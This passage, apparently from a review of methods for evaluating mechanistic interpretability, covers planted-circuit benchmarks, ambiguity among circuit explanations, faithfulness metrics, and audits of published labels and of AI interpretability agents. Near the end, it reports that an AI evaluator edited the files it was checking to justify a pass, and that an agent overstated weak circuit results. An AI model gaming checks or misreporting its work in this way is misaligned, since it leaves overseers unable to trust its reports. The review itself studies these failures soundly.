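| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The categories are easy to get right. An agent that always answered "mapper", the most common category, would score 44%. Qwen put two-thirds of the components in the right category, but its descriptions earned only a quarter of the available marks, so an agent can categorise a component correctly and still misdescribe its function.

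Identifying the task is weak evidence too, since an agent can guess it from the examples. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without telling it what steps to take. It identified the task as often as their own system did with the same underlying model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four others it never loaded the network.

One failure illustrates the difference between locating a behaviour and understanding its computation. In a network that flags spam words, an MLP layer detects keywords at each position. An agent proposed that the layer also combined information from earlier tokens. It planned to test this by patching the layer at the spam words, ablating one neuron and looking for a drop in performance. A drop would have shown that the layer matters, which the agent already knew, but not whether it uses earlier tokens.

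Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, trained networks to use different algorithms for the same task, to test whether a method could tell the algorithms apart. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms sort the list first, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. They trained 100 networks on each algorithm, and every network was at least 96% accurate.

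One method alters the parts of a network that don't affect its behaviour, then checks whether the altered copy's activations resemble the original's more than they resemble another network's. The score is 0 if the copy always resembles the original more, and 1 if it does so only half the time. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting network and one counting network averaged 0.01. The method can detect that two networks use different algorithms even when their accuracy is similar, but it doesn't identify either algorithm.

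Other researchers try to recover the program a network implements. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) attempts this on compiled networks, and *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extends it to small GPT-2-style models trained in the ordinary way. The latter's method often extracts a short, readable program that implements the same algorithm as the network.

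### Whether planted mechanisms are too clean

Lindner and colleagues describe tests on compiled models as a minimum bar. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that a method that fails on InterpBench will not give faithful results in large language models. The small gradients weaken this argument, because a method could fail on a planted circuit for reasons that don't apply to an ordinary network.

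A method's success on InterpBench is even harder to interpret. Each InterpBench model performs one task, and training places each step of its algorithm in whole heads or MLP layers. The benchmark therefore can't show how well a method works when several computations share a head, or when one computation is spread over many heads.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, objects to any test that relies on a known answer. Researchers who know the answer may credit a method with finding it when their own knowledge guided them. They may also design methods that find only the simple mechanisms they already expect. Lindsay would test the tools on trained networks whose algorithm nobody knows, and judge each explanation by new experiments based on it. Small networks reverse-engineered after training, such as those for modular addition, come closer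 to this ideal. But their mechanisms are known only through the same kind of analysis that a benchmark is supposed to check.

Researchers have recently tried to combine a known answer with a realistic model. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) distils algorithms into pretrained language models, and the *MIB* benchmark scores circuits on their faithfulness, so it doesn't need a true circuit. Geng and colleagues' results in pretrained models show the risk of relying on that score. When they compared pairs of circuits found by four automatic methods, the circuit with the better faithfulness score was the worse match to the model's answers in 13% to 24% of pairs, even with resampling.

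Sun and Toneva checked their method against earlier studies of the indirect object task, which had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Pairs of models from the same family had average scores of 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. These scores agree with the earlier studies, although those studies relied on interpretation to identify the circuits.

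Khan and colleagues tested three of their agents on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. The researchers worked out the roles of its ten components themselves, using targeted interventions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly and two partly, and GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had received the highest description grade on the planted circuits, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong. When a component's signal correlated with the answer, Gemini often treated this as evidence that the component helped produce the answer. The Llama circuit included components whose outputs pointed to the answer but which had little effect when ablated. The planted test contained no such components, because every component in it had a real role. Ten components are a small sample, but an agent's rank on the planted circuits did not predict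 its rank on this one.

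## Whether repeated analyses find the same explanation

When nobody knows a network's true mechanism, researchers accept an explanation because it meets some criterion, such as high faithfulness or high interchange intervention accuracy. Meeting the criterion is good evidence only if conflicting explanations fail it. Researchers have looked for conflicting explanations that also meet the criterion by listing the possible explanations of tiny networks, and by repeating analyses of language models with different inputs or settings.

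### Every explanation of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides the field's methods into two strategies. "Where-then-what" finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets its components, as Wang and colleagues did for the indirect object task. "What-then-where" starts with an algorithm and searches the network for parts that match the algorithm's variables under interchange interventions, as distributed alignment search does. Méloux and colleagues applied both strategies to networks small enough that they could try almost every candidate.

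The network in their main example computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three units each. They found 85 circuits in it that still gave the right answer on every input after they removed the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to assign each unit in a circuit a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, about 45,500 in total.

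They tested only two algorithms for the second strategy, and the network matched both perfectly, in 159 different alignments. One algorithm works much like the subtracting network described earlier, and the other like the adding network. If interchange intervention accuracy is the only criterion, the network implements both.

Another of their exclusive-or networks shows how such ambiguity arises. One unit's activation is lowest when both bits are 1, higher when only one is, and highest when neither is. To give the unit a two-valued label, a researcher has to choose a threshold. The unit computes "not both" if the threshold is below the middle level and "neither" if it is above. Both labels fit the activations, but they lead to different accounts of the later units. Part of the ambiguity comes from insisting on logic gates, since a three-valued label, such as "how many bits are 0", would cover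 both.

Some of the interpretations barely differ. In the same circuit, the output unit receives two signals that are never both 0, and some pairs of interpretations differ only in what the unit would do if both were 0. The counts therefore overstate how many substantially different algorithms fit.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer units for each gate.

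Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested every subset of some small groups of neurons. For the question "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", whose answer is Scar, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about who the main character is. The model then answered "Simba" instead.

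Across similar questions in three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, a few of the 12 neurons were usually enough to change the model's preferred answer. The whole group changed it in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Therefore, not every neuron in such a group is necessary. Both subsets could carry the same information, so this result doesn't establish that there are two rival algorithms.

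### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether the lack of a unique explanation is a problem. Several explanations can serve equally well if the purpose is to predict or control a network. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

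If uniqueness matters, choosing the smallest circuit isn't enough, because one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a circuit that gives a completely different explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out and testing it against several criteria.

Some of the ambiguity is unavoidable because, as Sun and Toneva point out, one circuit can have different interpretations at different levels of detail. Researchers therefore have to choose the level before they compare interpretations. If they could instead choose whatever variables made two networks match, any two networks with the same outputs would count as having the same interpretation.

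Ambiguity in functional labels matters most when two labels predict different results for an intervention or prompt that nobody has tried. For example, "not both" and "neither" give different values for the unit whenever exactly one bit is 1. The better label depends on whether later units treat the middle level like the highest or the lowest.

### How the measurement changes the score

A circuit in a language model rarely reproduces the behaviour perfectly, so researchers compare faithfulness scores. These scores depend on how the researchers ablate the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same ablation choices.

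Miller and colleagues retested the indirect object circuit, which had originally scored 87%. They varied whether they ablated whole components or single connections, whether they inserted averages or values from another prompt, and whether they ablated at every token position or respected the positions that the circuit specifies. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. They argue that with other choices, the original researchers might have trusted their circuit much less or included different connections.

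Even the order of averaging and dividing affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75 / 2.05, or about 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average 287.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues used the second and obtained much higher scores for the same circuit, including tens of thousands of per cent on a few prompts.

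Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that such extreme scores come mainly from the denominator. When the full model has almost no preference between the answers, a small absolute error becomes a very large percentage. The circuit isn't necessarily worse on those prompts, so comparing percentages between prompts is misleading.

The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues examined a compiled transformer that, like the example from Tracr, calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". One connection carries each token's position to the attention head. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing the connection's value with its value on another input doesn't change the output, and by this test the connection isn't part of the circuit. Setting the value to zero removes the position information,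 so by that test the connection is essential.

An earlier comparison of three discovery methods that resample activations used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, and all three appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit instead, all three recovered it perfectly. They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. On the indirect object task, mean ablation requires only a circuit that picks the right name, but with zero ablation the circuit must also work out that the next word should be a name.

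Yavuz found an equally sharp contrast in trained networks. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 neurons to zero weakened the model's preference for the right capital by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from other questions about capitals had almost no effect. The activations hardly varied between questions, so the neurons supplied a constant that the model's output depended on, rather than information about a particular country.

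Some variation would remain even if every analysis used the same method. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measured the causal effects of connections in GPT-2 small without the usual approximations, and found that the connections' importance still varied between inputs. The paper suggests that a stable "functional core" might exist inside circuits whose outer parts vary.

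### 75 circuits for copying a sequence

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found such a core in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used a copying task in which the model reads a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" and has to predict "D". The tokens were random words. Four conditions each used words from a different band of frequency in the training data, and a fifth mixed the bands. For each model and condition, they ran ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, on three separate samples of prompts.

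The resulting circuits looked different. The researchers measured overlap as the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also larger than those for common words. Someone who compared one circuit per band might have concluded that the model has a special mechanism for rare words.

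However, two circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.385 in that model, so most of the variation had nothing to do with word frequency. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference "phantom specialization" and tested it in several ways:

- **The shared core.** Connections that appeared in all five conditions recovered between 14% and 71% of a full circuit's accuracy, and the share fell as models grew. Connections that appeared in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters.
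- **Transfer.** The researchers added the connections unique to one band to the five-condition core. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% as large as the gain on the band itself.
- **Interchange interventions.** They replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

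The interchange interventions are the weakest of these tests. In three of the five models, the last layer scored best, and the residual stream there practically contains the answer. Swapping the residual stream at that layer would transfer the answer even if the model had computed it differently for rare and common words. The transfer test is more informative because it concerns the connections that made the circuits look specialised.

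Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLPs in those layers did the reverse.

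The same analysis detected that these six models used different components for the two rules. Circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated runs on one rule, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This control makes it unlikely that the tests simply miss specialisation. But the two routes in these models are very distinct, and the tests might miss a subtler division in a pretrained model.

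The researchers also repeated the structural and transfer tests on subject–verb agreement, where the model chooses between "is" and "are". Again, the circuits differed, and connections from one band worked on the others. In one model, the circuit kept a small advantage of 1.9 points on the band it came from.

### Keeping connections or keeping components

The core's accuracy depends heavily on which connections the test leaves intact. Suppose an attention head has connections to 21 other components, and a circuit includes only one of them, a connection to another head. An edge-level evaluation keeps only that connection, while a source-level evaluation keeps all 21 because the circuit includes at least one connection from that head.

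In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the connections common to all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% under edge-level evaluation. Source-level evaluation raised this by 85 percentage points because it included the effects of connections that the discovery method had removed. Source-level evaluation alone would have made the few shared connections look like an almost complete explanation, and hidden the fact that different sets of additional connections can complete it.

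Source-level scores are not always higher. The indirect object circuit scored higher when Miller and colleagues tested it by its connections instead of its heads. They measured logit difference, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues measured accuracy. A circuit's logit difference can exceed the full model's if the ablation removes signals that oppose the right answer. Whether the score rises or falls, a claim about particular connections needs a test of those connections.

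### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would report the same thing about GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Mahale kept the model and task fixed and varied the discovery method, ablation, corrupted prompts, metric, size threshold, prompt variant and random sample, using only options with precedents in published work. This gave 15,840 combinations of settings. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the preset threshold, leaving 7,561 in which one did.

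A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim that named the part of the model where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large the circuit is. If n_c of the N settings yield claim c, the chance that two randomly chosen settings disagree is:

F = 1 − Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The result was 73.2%. The most common claim was a large circuit in the early layers (41.1%), followed by a small circuit in the late layers (28.5%).

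Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale dropped size from the claim and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Among random circuits of the same sizes, 38.2% of pairs disagreed, so the discovered circuits contain information about location. Standardising the metric, the most influential setting, lowered the original disagreement rate only to 59.4%.

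The "early" and "late" explanations may describe different parts of the same mechanism. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, early heads detect the repeated name and late heads copy the correct one. A very small circuit could contain mainly the last steps, while a larger one could include many of the earlier steps. It would then be a mistake to present either explanation as the whole mechanism. However, circuit size can't explain the disagreement between circuits of equal size.

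The surviving settings are also an uneven sample, because settings that used one of the four metrics almost always produced a circuit, while settings that used another failed 78% of the time. The 73.2% therefore depends on the mix of settings and isn't an estimate of how often real analysts would disagree.

Mahale knew of the earlier result on copying and tested whether the varied circuits were functionally equivalent. Two circuits agreed about 60.3% of the time on whether a prompt was one they got right. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

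κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa was 0.015, which implies a chance agreement of about 59.7%. Knowing which prompts one circuit got right barely helped predict which ones another would get right. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not different descriptions of the same mechanism.

### Why the two verdicts differ

Both studies found that a discovery method can return more than one set of connections. They reached different conclusions about whether these sets share a mechanism, but they examined different kinds of variation and measured function differently.

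| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Task | copying a sequence | indirect object task |
| What varied | word frequency and the sample of prompts | mainly the method of analysis |
| Circuits' accuracy | in models above 70M, at least 80% of the model's | from about 51% to 95% |
| Test of function | whether connections help in other conditions | whether circuits succeed on the same prompts |
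| Verdict | one mechanism | no common function |

Bayat Makou and colleagues chose the copying task because it has a single rule, which also makes the first verdict more likely. Circuits can differ in more ways on the indirect object task, because some attention heads counteract the name movers and others act as backups for them.

What the researchers varied matters at least as much. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one method, one kind of ablation and one threshold per model for their main comparison. Mahale changed the ablation. According to Miller and colleagues, this changes what the circuit has to do, so some of Mahale's circuits had to meet different requirements.

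Many of the circuits also did the task badly. A third of the surviving circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest were right on about half of the prompts. Two circuits that leave out most of the mechanism can fail in unrelated ways, whatever the full model does.

But Mahale also found a kappa close to zero for large, accurate circuits. This doesn't settle whether the circuits share a mechanism, because two circuits can contain the same main mechanism but each lack different supporting connections, and so fail on different prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that their circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples, without correcting for chance. If two circuits were each 88% accurate and made independent errors, they would agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or about 79%, of examples. At 96% accuracy, they would agree on about 92%. By this rough calculation, their circuits may also have made largely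 unrelated errors, even though the circuits' connections transferred between conditions.

Agreement on individual prompts therefore doesn't settle whether circuits share a mechanism in either study. The evidence for a single mechanism in the copying task comes from the shared core and the transfer test, but Mahale didn't check for a shared core or run the transfer test on the indirect object circuits. A fairer comparison would take accurate circuits of equal size from different settings and check whether adding the connections unique to one improves another.

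The result for copying may not extend to every change of input either. Wu and colleagues changed the wording of sentences in GPT-2 small's subject–verb agreement task and found two groups of circuits with almost no overlap. In one case, they patched a circuit into another sentence, and it encouraged a singular verb instead of the expected plural. This is a difference in function, but one example can't show how common such failures are.

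### Labels based on one circuit

If Bayat Makou and colleagues are right, a functional label is safer for a component that keeps reappearing. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, all 25 heads with the standard induction attention pattern were in the core shared by every condition. Of the connections unique to one band, 87–93% appeared in only one of three repeated runs. A label such as "rare-word head" based on those connections would describe a chance result from a single run.

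In Mahale's results, changing only the random sample of prompts had almost no effect on how often claims disagreed. An analyst who repeats a run with the same settings could therefore get a stable answer that would change under another reasonable choice of metric or ablation. *CIRCUS* (2026) addresses this by running many configurations and sorting connections into core, contingent and noise according to how often they recur. So far it has covered only short factual prompts in models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, and its categories depend on which configurations the analyst includes.

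Finding a component in repeated analyses supports its place in a circuit, but not the description of what it does. Mahale's claims likewise concern layers and sizes, so their instability doesn't refute a label such as "name mover". The best evidence for that label, the copy score, doesn't depend on which components are counted as part of the circuit.

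## Audits of published claims and proposed standards of evidence

To test a component's published label, researchers have to go back to the circuit and check what the component does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could label components, and also came to doubt some of the human labels.

### An agent that labels components

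One audit used six circuits that researchers had already found and labelled. Two perform the indirect object task, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The other four compare years, complete acronyms, recall an object's colour and track which object is in which box. The circuits range from 8 to 64 components.

The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, receives the list of components and 20 prompts, so it only has to work out what the parts do. It studies one component at a time:

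1. It reads where the component attends on ten of the prompts, and which tokens its output would promote.
2. It proposes several hypotheses about the component's role.
3. It designs experiments to decide between them, including activation patching and prompts of its own.
4. It revises the hypotheses and repeats the experiments until it settles on a description.

Claude then groups the components by their descriptions. A component took 14.2 tool calls on average, spread over 4.5 rounds.

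To compare the results with the published labels, GPT-5 matched each description to the closest label for that circuit. Agreement was fairly high but usually not perfect. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass did about as well as the agent.

Picking the closest description is a lenient test. In one run, the agent concluded that name mover 9.9 finds the person who receives something, and that its output carries structural information rather than particular names. The second claim contradicts the copy score Wang and colleagues measured. A judge choosing among six descriptions could still reasonably match the agent's conclusion with "name mover".

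### Labels that fit only some of the time

Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous token head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 texts from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. It attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The head may still perform its role in the circuit on the indirect object prompts, but the label suggests that it generally attends to the previous token in other text too.

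They also retested the 40 "value fetcher" heads of the box-tracking circuit in LLaMA-7B, which should attend to the right object. On 500 prompts, 28 of the 40 attended most to the right object less than half the time. That can still be better than chance, because each prompt names several objects. The heads also differ from one another:

| Head | Attends most to the right object | Output most strongly promotes a wrong object |
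|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 90% | 0% |
| 18.3 | 89% | 2% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% |

Head 24.5 seems to retrieve objects, but often the wrong ones. Head 14.13 rarely attends to the right object and doesn't promote the wrong ones either, so it probably does something else.

### Memorised answers

A model's agreement with a published label is weak evidence if its training data included the paper. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the indirect object circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the name mover, S-inhibition and induction heads correctly but added two wrong heads to the duplicate token class. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit.

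The ordinary runs showed little sign of this. Claude never said it recognised the task, it mostly used its own wording, and its labels were imperfect. For the box-tracking circuit, Claude said it did not know the published findings but guessed an algorithm broadly similar to the published one.

To see whether the systems used the experiments at all, the researchers mixed noise into the results:

noisy result = (1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

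On the indirect object task, agreement with the published labels barely changed until α passed 0.7, then fell substantially. Memory alone can't explain that drop. At lower values of α, the model may have been relying on memory, or it may have detected the pattern despite the noise, since the real results still had at least 30% of their weight.

Scores for automated labels can be hard to interpret even when there is no published answer for the labeller to have memorised. *Automating Interpretability with Agents* describes an agent that labels sparse autoencoder features. The agent scored the same as a fixed labelling program, and human experts scored lower than both. Either the experts wrote worse descriptions or the score measures something other than the quality of a description.

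### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published labels. If two heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model. They swap the QK matrices of two heads and, separately, their OV matrices, and measure how far the model's predictions move on 40 prompts:

distance = ½ (D_QK + D_OV)

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the predictions before and after a swap, which is 0 if nothing changes. The silhouette score then rates a grouping. If a is a head's average distance to the rest of its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group, then:

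s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.20 and b = 0.25 scores 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. The grouping's score is the average over all heads, and a positive score means heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. The test covers five circuits and excludes the one that compares years, because all of that circuit's attention heads belong to one group.

| Circuit | Researchers' groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | Random groups |
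|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.28 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| Coloured objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.28 |
| Box tracking | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

The researchers' groups scored higher than random ones every time, so they reflect something real about the heads. But the scores are low. The coloured objects circuit scored 0.02, which means its heads are almost as interchangeable across groups as within them. The agent's best run on acronyms scored higher than the researchers' grouping, but it was the best of fifteen groupings of only eight heads.

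Two heads with a low score might still do the same thing but read and write along different directions of the residual stream, so that swapping their weights causes damage. Like faithfulness, the score doesn't depend on the names given to the heads. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

### Rerunning the experiments

A published explanation can also fail because the experiments behind it don't run, or don't show what the report claims. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an evaluator on Claude Code that reruns the experiments and completes a pass-or-fail checklist. The evaluator checks whether the conclusions match the results, whether a fresh run without access to the report reproduces them, and whether the findings carry over to new models or data.

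The audit covered 30 projects. AI agents had produced 20 of them, 10 replicating known results and 10 attempting open questions. The other 10 were repositories by human researchers, including those for ROME and function vectors. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check.

These rates are weak evidence about the field. Bai and colleagues chose the projects themselves, and agents produced two-thirds of them. An item counted as failed if any of three runs failed it, and the checklist penalises redundant code as well as wrong calculations.

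One agent reported that its results strongly supported its circuit for the indirect object task, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it slightly preferred the wrong name. Another agent proposed a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, but ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of a random ablation. A third reported a correlation of 0.66 calculated from the first 20 examples, while the full dataset gave 0.72.

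The faults in human-written repositories were often more mundane. For example, the repository for the study of lookbacks and beliefs contained a notebook that would not open because a brace was missing. This error prevents a rerun but isn't evidence against the finding.

Three of the researchers reviewed the projects by hand, one reviewer per project. The evaluator caught 67 of the 87 problems they found and reported 51 more. The reviewers rated its judgements above 4.7 out of 5, though they were rating their own team's system. Overall agreement between the evaluator and the reviewers was above 80%, and fell to about 45% when the evaluator could read the projects but not run code. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, so the team restricted its access.

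### An audit of causal claims

Code may run correctly without supporting the claim its authors draw from it. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers for identification assumptions, the conditions under which a result would establish a causal claim. For activation patching, they list three: the circuit includes every causal pathway, the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and the metric captures the behaviour in question.

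They picked the papers deliberately, to cover circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. One person coded all ten.

| Question | Papers |
|---|---|
| Is there a causal claim in the abstract? | 2 explicit, 8 implicit; none names the assumptions behind it |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all |
| Is there a test that could falsify the claim? | 0 yes, 3 partly, 7 no |
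| Does a score such as faithfulness replace the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

The two papers that separated scores from assumptions were both about how methods fail. In one, Makelov and colleagues studied patches that work through dormant pathways.

Some of Lin and Liu's coding is debatable. They record no falsification test for the indirect object paper, but Wang and colleagues' completeness test produced evidence against the assumption that the circuit includes every causal pathway, even if Wang and colleagues did not describe it in those terms. Lin and Liu also describe the paper as patching 10 heads, although the circuit has 26.

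An extension to 30 papers provides weaker evidence. Two people coded the papers from abstracts and basic details and again found no dedicated sections on assumptions, but a reader can't tell from an abstract whether the paper contains one. The coders often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (kappa = 0.26). Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 of the papers as using a score in place of assumptions, depending on how they resolved the disagreements. The first ten papers support the more modest conclusion that authors rarely collect their assumptions where a reader can check them.

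### What a paper should disclose, and who should check it

Lin and Liu want authors to adopt a convention from econometrics. Authors would state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and how their experiments support it. In the main text, they would number their assumptions and give the evidence for each and the result that would count against it. They would also explain how their conclusions change if an assumption fails. If Wang and colleagues had listed "patching does not activate parallel circuits", a reviewer could have asked for a test before the paper on dormant pathways appeared. Lin and Liu admit that such lists could turn into boilerplate.

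Lan and colleagues begin with the dispute over group multiplication but are more concerned with what happens after publication. Replications, negative results and small corrections now end up in forum posts and private messages, where few people find them. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post this material and use it to write and revise shared guidelines. A guideline might require running a method on a random network or trying several kinds of corrupted prompt. Software would record which assumptions each claim rests on and flag the claim if any of them were refuted.

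This would suit a case like head 2.6, whose label needs a note on how often it holds rather than a new paper. Lan and colleagues warn against treating a passed checklist as proof of quality. Their platform also depends on active users, which it doesn't yet have.

### What counts as an explanation

Neither proposal says what a mechanistic explanation has to contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions:

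- **Model-level.** It explains the network itself, without the prompting methods and tools around it.
- **Ontic.** It refers to things that really exist in the network, and not just to convenient fictions.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** It follows the process from input to output without gaps.
- **Falsifiable.** Some result could show that it is wrong.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also closely match the network's activations, layer by layer. In the exclusive-or example, "OR minus AND" is behaviourally faithful to the adding network but not explanatorily faithful. On the input (1,1), it predicts that both hidden units are 1, but in the adding network both are 0.

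The clock account of addition in GPT-J doesn't yet meet this demanding standard, because nobody has shown how layers 14 to 18 combine the two angles. The standard also doesn't resolve a problem with matching an explanation's steps to activations. The match requires a translation between them, and Sutter and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible translation can match almost any algorithm to a network.

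Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends partly on who needs it. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a less precise account than someone who has to guarantee its safety. The choice of method also introduces assumptions. A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, already assumes that features lie along directions and are rarely active.

### Explaining the whole

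Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that researchers should describe a system's functional organisation, meaning how its parts work together, because explaining single decisions or listing influential inputs will not reveal how the system behaves in new situations. Their procedure, borrowed from biology, is to divide a behaviour into simpler functions, find the part that performs each one, and then rebuild the system from the description.

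Their main example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues traced it through five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Early units detect simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and the last detect full curves. The researchers varied the colour and fill of artificial curves to check that the units weren't responding to particular curved objects. They then set the weights of a new network by hand, following their description of the circuit, and it responded to the same images much as the original did.

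Kästner and Crook call the rebuilding a severe test, one that a false account would probably fail. It is harder to pass than a plausibility check because a vague description can't be turned into weights. But a hand-built adding network would match the outputs of the subtracting one perfectly, so the test is severe only if researchers also compare the networks' internal computations.

The strongest reason given for wanting this kind of explanation is that models fail in unexpected ways. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary testing had not predicted this. The mistake made sense once researchers found units that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name.

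Critics say that large networks are too complex for this approach. Kästner and Crook reply that the same patterns recur throughout a network, so nobody has to inspect every parameter, and that an abstract description is sometimes enough. They concede that only trying will show how far a given network can be decomposed. The curve circuit is a good reason to try, but it covers only one function in the early layers of one network, far less than the whole network they want to explain.

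### Judging explanations by their use

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explains that it has given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. The team recommends starting with simple methods such as prompting, steering and probing, and adding complexity or designing new methods only once these baselines have failed. It says curiosity-driven work "can be very effective, but can also get caught in rabbit holes", so it recommends setting a time limit for such work and validating the results on a proxy task.

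*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model was aware of being evaluated, where simply steering the model's activations worked better than complex methods. That is a good reason to try steering first, but we can't tell from one success how often simple methods will be enough.

Lan and colleagues object that practical success needs standards too, because someone has to define what it means to steer a model well, and a benchmark can miss the cases that matter once people use the model. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* likewise criticises judging interpretability tools by a chosen downstream metric. A reader who commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that a demand for foreseeable uses might rule out the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories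 would be good for.

Both sides want experiments that could prove them wrong, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the detail an explanation needs depends on its purpose. The two sides disagree about whether an accurate account of a mechanism is worth pursuing before anyone has a use for it, and whether success at a task can replace such an account.

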